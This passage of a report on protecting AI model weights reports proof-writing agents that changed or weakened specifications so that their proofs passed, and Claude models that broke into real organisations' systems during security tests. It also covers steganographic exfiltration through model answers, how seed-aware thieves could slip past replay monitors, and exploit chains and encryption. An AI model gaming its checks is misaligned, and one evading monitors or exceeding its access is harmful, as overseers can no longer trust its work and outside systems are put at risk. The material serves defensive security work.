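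Brown and colleagues describe this result as sixteenfold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. Other results are weaker. At 0.58 bits per weight, the small model's score fell to 48.4%. The larger Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at 3 bits per weight, and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. But the larger model was retrained on only 50 million tokens, so comparing the two isn't a fair test of size. The most alarming figure, 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, comes from measuring how closely the restored weights matched the originals, and nobody tested whether that model still worked.

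The saving also depends on how the developer stores the weights. If the terabyte consists of 16-bit weights, compressing them to 1.15 bits each cuts the theft from 93 days at 1 megabit per second to just under 7. If the weights are already stored at 8 bits each, the saving is only sevenfold, and the theft takes 13 days. Both are large losses for the defender, so a sensible developer would base its limit on outgoing data on the compressed size.

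To estimate the effect on a real theft, Brown and colleagues imagine an attacker who has already broken into a server that answers the public and can read the unencrypted weights. The attacker can't carry out a disk, and the defender inspects outgoing traffic to make sure it looks like ordinary answers. So the attacker hides the data inside answers to accounts that he or she controls. Hiding data in innocent-looking material is called *steganography*. The time in days is

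$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s},$$

where $M$ is the size of the model in bits, $c$ the fraction left after compression, $E$ the bits each user receives per day, $N$ the number of accounts the attacker controls, and $s$ the share of the output that can carry hidden data. Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, as many as 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of up to 10%. With those upper figures and their assumed compression to $1/32$, the formula gives the following times:

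| What each user receives per day | Full weights | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same and 1 image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the attacker's chance of finishing a theft that takes $T$ days is $0.999^T$. For text alone, that chance rises from 0.2% with the full weights to 83% with weights compressed to $1/32$ of their size. That is more compression than worked well in the experiments, but fourteenfold compression, which is better supported, still gives about 430 days and a 65% chance.

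The daily chance of detection is a guess, and it doesn't change with the attacker's speed, which can't be right for a theft lasting seven minutes. The table is more useful for comparing kinds of output. Adding speech matters more than compressing the weights, which suggests an easy precaution of sending text from the protected servers and turning it into speech on machines elsewhere. Thirty minutes of speech at 150 words a minute is about 1,000 times smaller as plain text than as the audio in this example. Brown and colleagues recommend this kind of separation.

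They also tried three defences that change the weights themselves. The first, extra training meant to hinder compression, made it only 3 to 10% harder. The second regularly rearranges the weights without changing what the model computes, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker can largely undo this with standard matrix methods, although rebuilding a whole model proved much harder than rebuilding one layer.

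Brown and colleagues prefer the third defence, a hidden *watermark* recording where and when a copy of the weights was kept. It takes a tenth of a second to compute and survived a short period of retraining, but they tested it on only one layer and didn't deliberately try to remove it. A watermark can't prevent a theft, but it could help a developer prove that a model is stolen and find out which site leaked it.

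All three defences change the weights that the developer verified, so the developer would have to verify the altered versions or show that the proof covers every alteration the chosen defence can make. A watermark that differs from site to site gives each site slightly different weights. Even a mathematically equivalent rearrangement can change the rounding, and rounding changes were enough to trigger the switches that Szász and colleagues planted.

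### Checking that the answers are the model's own

A developer can also reduce $s$, the share of each answer that a thief can use. A language model produces text one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the computer picks one at random according to those probabilities. The computer derives all its random choices from a number called the *seed*. Someone with the same model, question and seed can therefore repeat the calculation and see which token should have come out.

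*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence built on this. A gateway records every question, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server replays a random sample of them and looks for tokens that the model shouldn't have produced. Because the server already has the whole answer, it can check all the tokens in parallel, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating them.

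An honest server's output doesn't match the replay perfectly, because how busy the server is affects the order of additions, and therefore the rounding. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that over 98% of tokens match exactly. When a token doesn't match, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. A thief can hide data in the choice between alternatives, but if the checker would accept $k$ different tokens at some point in an answer, that choice can carry at most $\log_2 k$ bits, which is zero when only one token is acceptable.

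Adding up these limits, Rinberg and colleagues found that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the information in the output of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights. That slows a theft at least 200-fold, so stealing a one-terabyte model from servers that send out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a large difference for a company checking millions of answers.

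Rinberg and colleagues graded single tokens as safe, suspicious or dangerous but left open how many should raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, an alarm at the first dangerous token. In streams of 250 answers, it raised false alarms for nearly all the honest traffic. It also missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, because such a thief picks tokens that the model ranks highly and the rule counts only low-ranked tokens as dangerous.

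Their replacement collects evidence over many answers. Before monitoring starts, the developer measures how often an honest answer contains a mismatch at a point where the choice of token wasn't close. Suppose this happens in at most 5% of honest answers. In a simplified version, the monitor starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 10.5 after each answer with such a mismatch and by 0.5 after each answer without one. Honest answers don't raise the score on average, because $0.05 \times 10.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 1$. If a thief causes mismatches in half the answers, the score passes 200 within about eight answers. The real monitor combines seven such scores and raises an alarm at 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, provided that the questions and servers stay like those used for the measurement.

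The test caught every simulated theft by someone without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed can restrict the hidden data to near-ties, where mismatches are common even without theft. Against this attack, the test always caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token from one model but never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token from another within 250 answers.

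At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take more than 260 trillion tokens, so even an undetected thief would need a very long time or a very busy service. But a typical 256-bit encryption key could leak in about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't protect small secrets. Keys that unlock the weights should therefore never be on the server that generates the answers.

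The method also depends on a replay server that hasn't been compromised, records that nobody can alter, and a random sample that the thief can't predict. It assumes that data can't leave by another route, such as the timing of messages. An intelligence service would probably attack these assumptions first.

### Internal use or service to the public

So far the developer has lost little by isolating the AI. Even a tight limit on outgoing data leaves plenty of room for internal use. At two bytes per token, one megabit per second carries 62,500 tokens a second, enough text to keep about 11,000 people reading continuously. To stay within such a limit, Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's intermediate reasoning in the enclave and sending out only conclusions. They also suggest that the strong model send out only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models in the outer network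 would carry out. Programs that need large amounts of the model's output can run inside the enclave too.

Serving the public is much harder. An air-gapped network can't serve outsiders, and the SL5 Network has no publicly accessible part, so a developer that wants public users has to give up the air gap and rely on the limit on outgoing data. Brown and colleagues assume that a popular service has 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, which amounts to 3 terabytes a day. Sending that much would take an average speed of about 280 megabits per second, and at that speed an attacker could copy out a one-terabyte model in eight hours.

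Redwood Research guessed that a company's best model might generate only about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has weights, though it was very unsure and allowed for far more. On the assumptions above, a model with a trillion weights would generate a trillion tokens in a day and a half. The guess might still hold for a model that only a few customers or employees use.

Redwood Research proposes compressing the answers. The strong model runs in an inner data centre, and a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, runs both there and in an outer data centre. Since both sides can calculate what the weaker model would write, the inner data centre needs to send only enough information to correct the weaker model's predictions. In the best case, Redwood Research hoped for 0.1 bits per token, which would reduce the popular service's traffic out of the inner data centre to about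 0.8 megabits per second.

Tests have fallen well short of that. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed real chat answers to about a tenth of their size without losing any text, or about 1.7 bits per token. At that rate, the popular service would need about 13 megabits per second, still enough to carry a terabyte in a week. When the strong model rewrote its answers to mathematics problems as briefly as possible before compression, they shrank to 3 to 4% of their original size.

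The same researchers also tried a more radical method, in which a small model consults a much stronger one through yes-or-no questions. Anthropic's Haiku attempts a problem, asks Opus ten questions about its solution, and uses the answers to revise its work. Only those answers, ten bits per problem, have to leave the protected area. If a service handled a billion problems a day this way, a thief who controlled every bit would need 800 days to steal a terabyte.

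The protocol corrected 23 to 72% of Haiku's mistakes on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones, counting only problems that a stronger model could solve. But Haiku did almost as well on most of the tests when it answered its own questions, which means much of the gain came from Haiku checking its work rather than from Opus. Opus also had the correct answer in front of it while replying, which it wouldn't have in ordinary use. The method is a promising way to think about the problem, but most users would currently get little of the stronger model's value.

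Isolation also hampers training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured about 100,000 times as much traffic between two machines during training as during inference. Machines training one model together must keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, each exchange would involve about 1.3 terabytes, perhaps every ten seconds. Over a link of 1 megabit per second, a single exchange would take four months.

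Machines can exchange corrections less often. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cut the traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes with a known method that does so once every 500 steps. Thiergart and colleagues imagine a courier carrying disks between enclaves once a day, which at ten seconds a step would leave more than 8,600 steps between exchanges. Nobody knows whether a leading model would train well under those conditions, and the draft warns that training across several sites may become infeasible. If it does, a developer that needs more power or chips than one building can provide would have to choose between a smaller model and a weaker enclave.

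A developer that has finished its verified AI no longer faces that choice, since a finished model can run in one place. It can also start with internal use, where a low upload limit causes little disruption, and offer the public a weaker model whose theft it could tolerate. This would keep many of the AI's benefits from people outside the company, at least at first. If the developer later wants to open the strong model to them, text-only answers, heavy compression and replay checks would reduce the risk of theft, though none of them has yet been tested against a determined state. The Redwood Research author estimated a chance of about 25% that upload limits could cheaply stop all theft short of physical entry, and about 60% that they would be a useful line of defence.

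An intruder who can't take the weights out may still use the AI where it is. Someone who controls the servers could have the model plan a cyberattack and smuggle out only the plan, a few thousand words that would be too small for any practical limit on outgoing data to stop. To prevent that, the developer has to keep intruders out of the servers, and software flaws are one of the main ways in.

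## Removing software flaws, by search and by proof

An intruder can rarely get from the internet to a model's weights by using a single software flaw. Modern systems confine each program, so an intruder who takes one over gains only that program's rights. Capable intruders therefore use several flaws in a row. A working method of using a flaw is called an *exploit*, and a series of exploits is called an *exploit chain*.

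### From a first foothold to the weights

A break-in at an AI company might begin when a researcher opens a web page. A flaw in the browser lets the attacker run a small program, but the browser keeps it in a *sandbox*, away from the researcher's files. A second flaw, in the core of the operating system (the *kernel*), gives the attacker full control of the laptop, a step called *privilege escalation*. The attacker then waits for the researcher to log in to the company's servers and uses the same login to get in. Another kernel flaw gives control of one server, and a flaw in the management software gives control of the rest. Some of those servers are running the model to answer questions, so they have its unencrypted weights in memory.

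An air gap takes the web page out of this story, but an infected USB stick or software update can start the same chain.

The defender only has to break one link. Installing updates breaks any link that depends on a flaw the software's maker has fixed, but not links that depend on zero-days, for which no fix exists. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 exploitable flaws and the defender has fixed all but $r$ of them. If the attacker has a 5% chance of finding each remaining flaw, the probability of finding at least one is $1 - 0.95^r$.

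| Flaws fixed | Flaws left | Chance the attacker finds one | Chance of finding one in each of three such programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 99% | 98% |
| 950 | 50 | 92% | 79% |
| 990 | 10 | 40% | 6% |
| 999 | 1 | 5% | 0.01% |

In the table, nearly all the benefit comes from fixing the last 100 of the 1,000 flaws. This somewhat understates the benefit of the earlier fixes, because attackers and defenders with similar tools tend to find the same flaws. But the defender never knows how many flaws are left, so a long list of fixed ones is weak evidence that a system is safe.

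### AI has made flaws cheap to find

By mid-November 2026, the public register of software flaws had gained more than 100,000 entries for the year, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of them, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

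AI models have also learned to turn flaws into exploits. Anthropic tested this on Firefox flaws that its Opus 4.6 model had found. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while a newer model, Mythos Preview, produced 181. Mozilla had already fixed these flaws in the next version of Firefox, so this skill most endangers people who are slow to update.

In one run costing $1.2 million, OpenAI used an unreleased model to find and confirm 948 privilege-escalation flaws in the kernel of Linux, the operating system on most servers, and to write patches for them, according to its *A thousand fewer paths to root*. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that this is about $1,280 per flaw, each with an exploit that gives full control of the machine. Anyone with a comparable model could now buy the second link of the chain above for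 little more than the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur attacker.

These abilities also work outside the laboratory. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in 2026 in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, after a set-up mistake connected the models to the internet.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. By October, Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

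Far fewer fixes are visible than reported flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives its figures for 2 November. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94% of the ones they examined. Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws, of which the ledger marked 217, about 4%, as fixed.

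VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) takes this as a sign that Anthropic is overwhelming volunteers with reports. It counted nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 new fixes, and noted that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replied that some of this criticism misreads the numbers. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. By the end of November the count of fixes had risen to 629, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Such a large jump in four weeks suggests that the ledger had lagged behind actual repairs, but 629 is still only 12% of the disclosed flaws.

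Much of the delay comes from people having to check what the AI reports. One researcher used Claude to find a flaw that had been in Linux for 23 years. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that he had several hundred more possible flaws he couldn't report because he hadn't yet checked them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a programme in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits review every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it, because the models still produce many false alarms.

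For now this probably favours attackers. They need only one working exploit, while defenders have to confirm the flaw, write a fix, test it and install it everywhere. An AI developer is better placed than a volunteer maintainer, though, because it controls its own machines. Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A developer can also delete software it doesn't need, which removes any flaws in that software without anyone having to find them. Linux's maintainers did this with a batch of old drivers in 2026, TechSpot reported.

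### What a proof excludes

A search can't show that no flaws remain, however long it goes on. *Formal verification*, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification, can rule out whole classes of flaw at once.

The Linux code with the 23-year-old flaw kept messages in a fixed 112-byte block of memory, or *buffer*. Its programmer noted that this was enough for the longest message it had to hold. If a program copies a longer message into such a buffer, the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who chooses the message can often take control that way.

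Suppose a small program has to copy a message of $n$ bytes into a 112-byte buffer that begins at address $b$. A specification could require two things, for every possible message and every value of $n$:

- The program never writes outside the addresses $b$ to $b + 111$.
- If $0 \le n \le 112$, the buffer ends up holding the message. Otherwise the program reports an error and writes nothing.

The program first checks whether $n > 112$. If so, it reports an error. Otherwise, it copies byte $i$ to address $b + i$ for each $i$ from 0 to $n - 1$. The first requirement holds because copying begins only if $n \le 112$ and every byte copied has $i < n$, so $i$ is at most 111 and the address is at most $b + 111$. This proof covers the roughly $10^{270}$ messages that fit in the buffer, and all longer ones, without testing any of them.

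But many programming languages allow $n$ to be negative. A length of $-1$ sent by an attacker passes the check because $-1$ is not greater than 112. A common copying routine then reads the same bits as a positive number, about 18 quintillion, and overwrites memory until the machine crashes or the attacker takes control of it. A tester might never think to try $-1$, but someone writing the proof has to show that the copying routine receives a number between 0 and 112. They will fail, and so discover that the check for negative numbers is missing.

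A *proof assistant*, a program such as Rocq, Lean or Isabelle, checks every step of such an argument mechanically. It can't check whether the specification is right. If the specification's author typed 1,120 instead of 112, the proof assistant would accept a proof that a dangerous program meets the specification. The specification above also leaves out who may send messages, whether their contents should stay secret, and whether the chip writes to the address the program gives.

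Such mistakes occur in practice. Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in the verified part of Cryspen's encryption library, during a bitter public dispute with the company. One was an error in the specification itself.

### What people have proved, and the price

Formal verification has existed for decades, but it took so much work that people used it only for small programs. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), took about three person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The seL4 microkernel took about 25 person-years, including its design and a lot of new research, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that continues this work, completed a proof that seL4 on 64-bit Arm chips prevents programs from learning information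 without authorisation, under conditions listed by seL4's developers.

AI has changed how much effort verification takes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, two computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small kernel written for teaching. They describe the work in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026).

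| Project | Code verified | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 7,500 lines | 200,000 | About 25 person-years |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 lines | 1.6 million | Two researchers and AI agents, 102 days |

Even if both researchers worked every day, verifying xv6 took about a fortieth of the human labour per line that seL4 did. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because seL4's total includes designing the kernel, and the xv6 proof doesn't yet show that one program can't leak data to another. But the MIT researchers also built their proof method from scratch.

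The researchers' main theorem is about what a user sees. If a user types a command to print "hello world", for example, the machine can print only that or one of a short list of error messages. The proof had to cover the kernel's start-up code, its memory protection, several processors working at once, and sudden power cuts. It applies to the finished machine instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler. During this work, the researchers found ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program.

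AI also makes it practical to keep a proof up to date. Any change to xv6's source code moves addresses throughout the finished program and breaks many proofs. An agent typically repaired them in 35 minutes, after two prompts from a person, though the worst case took 12 hours. A developer who patches a verified kernel in an emergency could therefore have a new proof the same day.

The agents needed supervision. Early in the project they sometimes changed a specification to make its proof easier, or weakened it until it required nothing. Near the end, the two researchers discovered that their theorem about surviving power cuts guaranteed nothing, because it assumed that the machine started with a fresh disk after every crash. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

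Other projects show the same mixture. In Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an agent wrote 77,700 lines of verified security software with 20 to 40 times less human supervision than hand verification needs, but the proofs missed several critical defects. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that AI agents could prove all the necessary statements about seL4 for $0.9 million to $1.8 million. Tolmach and Klaus conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the difficult part is now deciding what to prove and what to assume.

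Linux is still too large to verify in practice. TechSpot gives its size as around 40 million lines. At the rate achieved for xv6, verifying it would take more than 3,000 person-years, even if the difficulty grew only in proportion to the length, and Linux changes every day. A developer who wants proofs therefore has to build a system small enough to verify.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

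RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres that only run finished models, with defences at SL5. The design is meant to protect the weights, the algorithms, and the questions and answers from both theft and alteration. It relies on strict partitions, data diodes, formally verified protocols between the partitions, and a design method RAND calls "concept-to-circuit".

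Partitioning the data centre into separate areas, or *realms*, stops an intruder in one from automatically controlling the others. A simple version might have an intake area that receives questions, a model area that holds the weights and computes answers, and a release area that sends the answers out. Someone who took over the intake area would see the questions but not the weights.

A typical data diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software flaw can make data flow backwards. The receiver also can't confirm that a message arrived, so senders often send each message more than once. If a link loses one message in 10,000 at random, sending each message three times reduces the loss to one in a trillion.

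Answers still have to leave the model area, however, so the developer would still need the upload limits and replay checks described earlier.

**Proved protocols.** Every link between partitions needs a *protocol*, a set of rules for the format of messages and how the receiver handles them. Attackers often get in through the program that reads incoming messages. A specification for the intake link might require that, whatever bytes arrive, the receiver either adds one question of limited length to its queue or discards the bytes, and changes nothing else. The 112-byte example is a tiny piece of a proof that a receiver meets such a specification. If the message format is simple, the whole receiving program could be shorter than xv6.

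RAND is also paying for a test on a protocol already in wide use. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux code with AI. The code handles the opening exchange of WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections. The project's sponsors hope to reduce the work from years to days or weeks, and plan to publish a description of the obstacles if they fail.

**From concept to circuit.** Designers first decide what the building is for and what it must never allow, then apply those decisions down to the individual circuits, including only the features the purpose requires. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a similar process, in which designers list the steps a data centre has to carry out, cut every step they can, define how each controlling part must behave, and repeat. The resulting design has custom equipment, fixed software,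 no networking, restricted deliveries and very few people on site. Comer and Young accept delays and interruptions in service, and judge that adding controls to a general-purpose design has limited upside.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) applies the same thinking to a single device, a tamper-resistant module that stores the weights and does all the computing inside. The module would have no general-purpose software and accept only a few kinds of request.

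RAND's design suits a verified AI unusually well, because the developer has finished training and doesn't want the weights to change. Fixed software and hardware also help with the rounding problem that Szász and colleagues exposed. If the machines always use the same precision, add numbers in the same order and process the same number of questions at a time, the developer can at least test the exact calculation that will run.

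This design is poorly suited to most other purposes. Repairing a flaw in fixed software may require a visit to the building and a new round of checks. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

RAND also believes that such centres can be built today with proven technology, although in 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach for the time being. Much of the change comes from giving up training, networking and frequent updates, each of which gives attackers many ways in. But proven parts can still fail in combination, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. SL5 remains a design goal until somebody has built a prototype and skilled attackers have spent months trying to break it.

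### Proofs about models of machines

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, would go much further. He expects AI to produce systems with proofs of safety quickly and cheaply, and wants to start with the hardware that AI runs on. He argues that provable protections in that hardware would allow firm limits on how much computing power AIs can use and on their ability to copy themselves.

A proof describes a mathematical model of a machine, and the real machine may behave differently. In the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich relied on the official mathematical description of RISC-V, a family of processors, and found a mistake in it. The description allowed one processor to accidentally restore another's access to memory just after the kernel had withdrawn that access. They also compared their model with results from an emulator and two processor designs, but acknowledge that such tests can't cover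 every case.

Attackers can exploit the difference without physical access to the machine. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. Every instruction in the program is legitimate, and a proof that assumes memory keeps its contents does not cover the flipped bits.

This reply is right about what proofs can't do, but it is a poor argument for unproved software, which depends on the same chips and has its own flaws. More importantly, the attacks that remain against proved software are harder to carry out. Rowhammer works only if the attacker can run a program on the machine, which a data centre with fixed software doesn't allow. Exploiting other gaps between model and machine requires tampering with chips before delivery or getting close enough to measure them. Few attackers can do that, whereas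 many can afford a kernel flaw at $1,280.

The case for proof is strongest for small parts that rarely change, such as the kernel, the programs that read messages between partitions, and the code that handles encryption keys. It is much weaker for the software that drives accelerators, which is large and changes with every generation of chips. A developer would do better to confine that software behind barriers that have been proved correct than to wait for a proof of all of it.

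### Using the AI in its own defence

A verified general AI could do much of this work itself, searching the developer's code for flaws, writing patches and constructing proofs, perhaps faster than any attacker's model could find a way in. But it can't help until it has been built, so the developer should use its own earlier, weaker models to secure the AI's development, then let the finished AI improve on their work.

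Relying on the AI to find flaws is also circular, because its good behaviour depends on the machine it runs on, and that machine is part of what it would be inspecting. An intruder who controls the server can let the AI do an honest review and then change "serious flaw in the login program" to "no flaws found" in its output.

The developer can avoid much of this problem by relying on results that other people and machines can check. If the AI reports a flaw, an engineer can try the exploit on an isolated copy of the system. If it supplies a proof, a proof assistant on a separate, disconnected computer can check every step, and this check works even if the AI was dishonest or its server was compromised. The developer should give very little weight to a bare assurance that the code is safe, because it contains nothing an engineer can check.

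The developer then has to trust the proof assistant. Lean, which many mathematicians use, turned out in 2026 to have a *soundness bug*, a flaw that can let a checker accept a false proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends extra tests whenever an AI has written the proof. Checking the same result with two independent proof assistants would help, because a bad proof would have to pass both. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent convert their whole proof from Rocq to Lean, and the conversion exposed an error in the tool that translates the RISC-V description for Lean.

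People also have to read the specification, which can take a long time. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines, and the statement of the main theorem about it depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines describing the processor. Other projects share the processor description, so many people can examine it, but the developer's own staff would have to read the rest. A verified AI could explain the definitions and point out suspicious ones, but staff should still read the definitions themselves, since an intruder could tamper with the explanation.

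The AI doesn't need permission to install its own patches. It can propose a patch with a proof, a separate machine can check both, and two people can approve and sign the result. This fits the rule by Thiergart and colleagues that enclaves holding model weights run only tested and signed code. If the AI's server held the signing keys, anyone who broke into it could sign any code.

The programs that encrypt the weights are among the first worth proving correct. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company now uses Lean to check new encryption code for Windows against published standards. Such a proof shows that the program carries out the intended encryption method. Whether an attacker can break the method itself is a separate mathematical question, on which AI has also made recent progress.

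## What encryption protects and where it stops

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right secret key can read it. How much this protects a verified AI depends on whether the developer is storing, moving or running the weights.

### Storage, transit and use

Developers normally encrypt stored weights with a *symmetric cipher*, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The standard choice is AES with a 256-bit key. A thief who copied the encrypted file and tried a billion billion keys every second would need more than $10^{51}$ years, on average, to find the right one.

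The same cipher protects weights in transit, but both the sending and receiving machines need the key. Machines that have never shared a secret usually agree on one through *public-key cryptography*, in which each party publishes one key and keeps a matching key private. Public-key methods are easier to attack mathematically than symmetric ciphers, and most of the discoveries of 2026 concern them.

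Encryption stops protecting the weights when the model runs. An accelerator has to multiply the user's input by the actual weights, because multiplying by encrypted ones would give meaningless results. The server therefore decrypts the weights first, and in a busy service they stay unencrypted in the memory of many accelerators all day. An intruder who can read that memory can copy the weights without a key. Confidential computing, which decrypts data only inside an isolated part of a processor, reduces this exposure but doesn't eliminate it.

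Everywhere else, the developer now has to guard a 32-byte key instead of a terabyte of weights. This helps because a key fits inside a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request without revealing them. But an intruder who controls an authorised server can send the device the same requests the server would.

A small key is also quick to steal. At 1 megabit per second, a terabyte takes 93 days to transfer, while a 256-bit key takes about a quarter of a millisecond. Someone who copied the encrypted file last year, perhaps from a backup that nobody watched closely because it was encrypted, needs only the key to complete the theft. A careful developer will therefore apply its upload limits and access rules to encrypted copies too.

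### Computing on encrypted weights

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer, so in principle a server could run a model without decrypting it.

A toy version shows how this is possible. The secret key is an odd number, say 1,001. To encrypt a bit (a 0 or a 1), the owner adds a small random even number and a random multiple of 1,001. To decrypt, the owner divides by 1,001 and checks whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). Here are two encryptions of the bit 1:

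$$1 + 6 + 57 \times 1001 = 57{,}064 \qquad 1 + 10 + 24 \times 1001 = 24{,}035$$

A server that doesn't know the key can multiply the two encrypted numbers and get 1,371,533,240. The owner divides that by 1,001, gets a remainder of 77, which is odd, and reads the answer as 1, which is correct because $1 \times 1 = 1$. Adding encrypted numbers works similarly, and a computer can build any calculation out of additions and multiplications of bits.

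The small remainders, here 7 and 11, grow with every step. If the server squares its result, the remainder should be $77^2 = 5{,}929$. That is more than 1,001, so the owner gets 924 instead and, because it is even, wrongly reads it as 0. Real schemes have to refresh the encrypted numbers before this happens, and refreshing is slow.

Running a language model on encrypted data is still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Some of the fastest research systems of early 2026 needed roughly 100 seconds on a GPU for each token from a model with eight billion weights, which would normally produce dozens of tokens a second. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion would need about three and a half hours of GPU time per token, or 72 days for a 500-token answer. A thousand GPUs sharing the work perfectly would still take an hour and three-quarters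 to produce that answer. Most of these systems are designed to hide the user's question from the server and leave the weights unencrypted. Encrypting the weights as well makes each multiplication take more computation.

Even if computing on encrypted weights took far less processing power, somebody would still have to decrypt the answers, and in the simplest arrangement the same key also unlocks the weights. But that key could stay in one small device, which would be far easier to guard than a hall full of accelerators. For now, the method might suit a few short, very sensitive calculations, but not the daily running of a general AI.

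### Splitting a key

If a developer keeps its only key in one place, a fire could leave it unable to decrypt its weights. Extra copies of the key guard against that but give thieves more targets. Suppose five sites each hold a full copy, and each has an independent 2% chance of theft per year. The chance that a thief gets at least one copy in a year is $1 - 0.98^5$, or 9.6%.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key into five shares so that any three recover it and any two reveal nothing. It relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the secret is 7, and all sums are remainders after division by 11. The developer picks a random parabola with the value 7 at $x = 0$, say $f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x^2$, and gives the five sites $f(1)$ to $f(5)$, which are 1, 10, 1, 7 and 6. The first three sites can recover the secret together:

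$$f(0) = 3f(1) - 3f(2) + f(3) = 3 - 30 + 1 = -26 \equiv 7 \pmod{11}$$

Someone with only two shares learns nothing about the secret, because exactly one such curve fits both shares for each of the eleven possible secrets. For a real key, the developer uses a prime larger than $2^{256}$ instead of 11.

A thief now has to rob at least three of the five sites. If the thefts are independent, the yearly chance of that is

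$$10 \times 0.02^3 \times 0.98^2 + 5 \times 0.02^4 \times 0.98 + 0.02^5 \approx 0.008\%.$$

The next table adds a 2% yearly chance that each site's copy or share is destroyed, again independently.

| Arrangement | A thief gets the key | The owner loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| Five full copies | 9.6% | 0.0000003% |
| Any three of five shares | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| All five shares needed | 0.0000003% | 9.6% |

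Real thefts are not independent. The five sites may use the same model of safe or the same administrator, and the computer that created the shares may have had a faulty random number generator. Even a 0.1% yearly chance of a failure that exposes all the shares at once raises the total risk from 0.008% to about 0.11%. Spreading the shares over different suppliers, buildings and staff then reduces the risk more than adding a sixth share.

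Undetected thefts also add up over time, giving a thief about a 4.6% chance of collecting three shares within ten years. The developer can reduce this risk to about 0.08% by refreshing the shares every year. It creates a new random parabola with the value 0 at $x = 0$, adds its values to the old shares, and has every site destroy the old ones. The key stays the same, but shares stolen in different years can't be combined to recover it.

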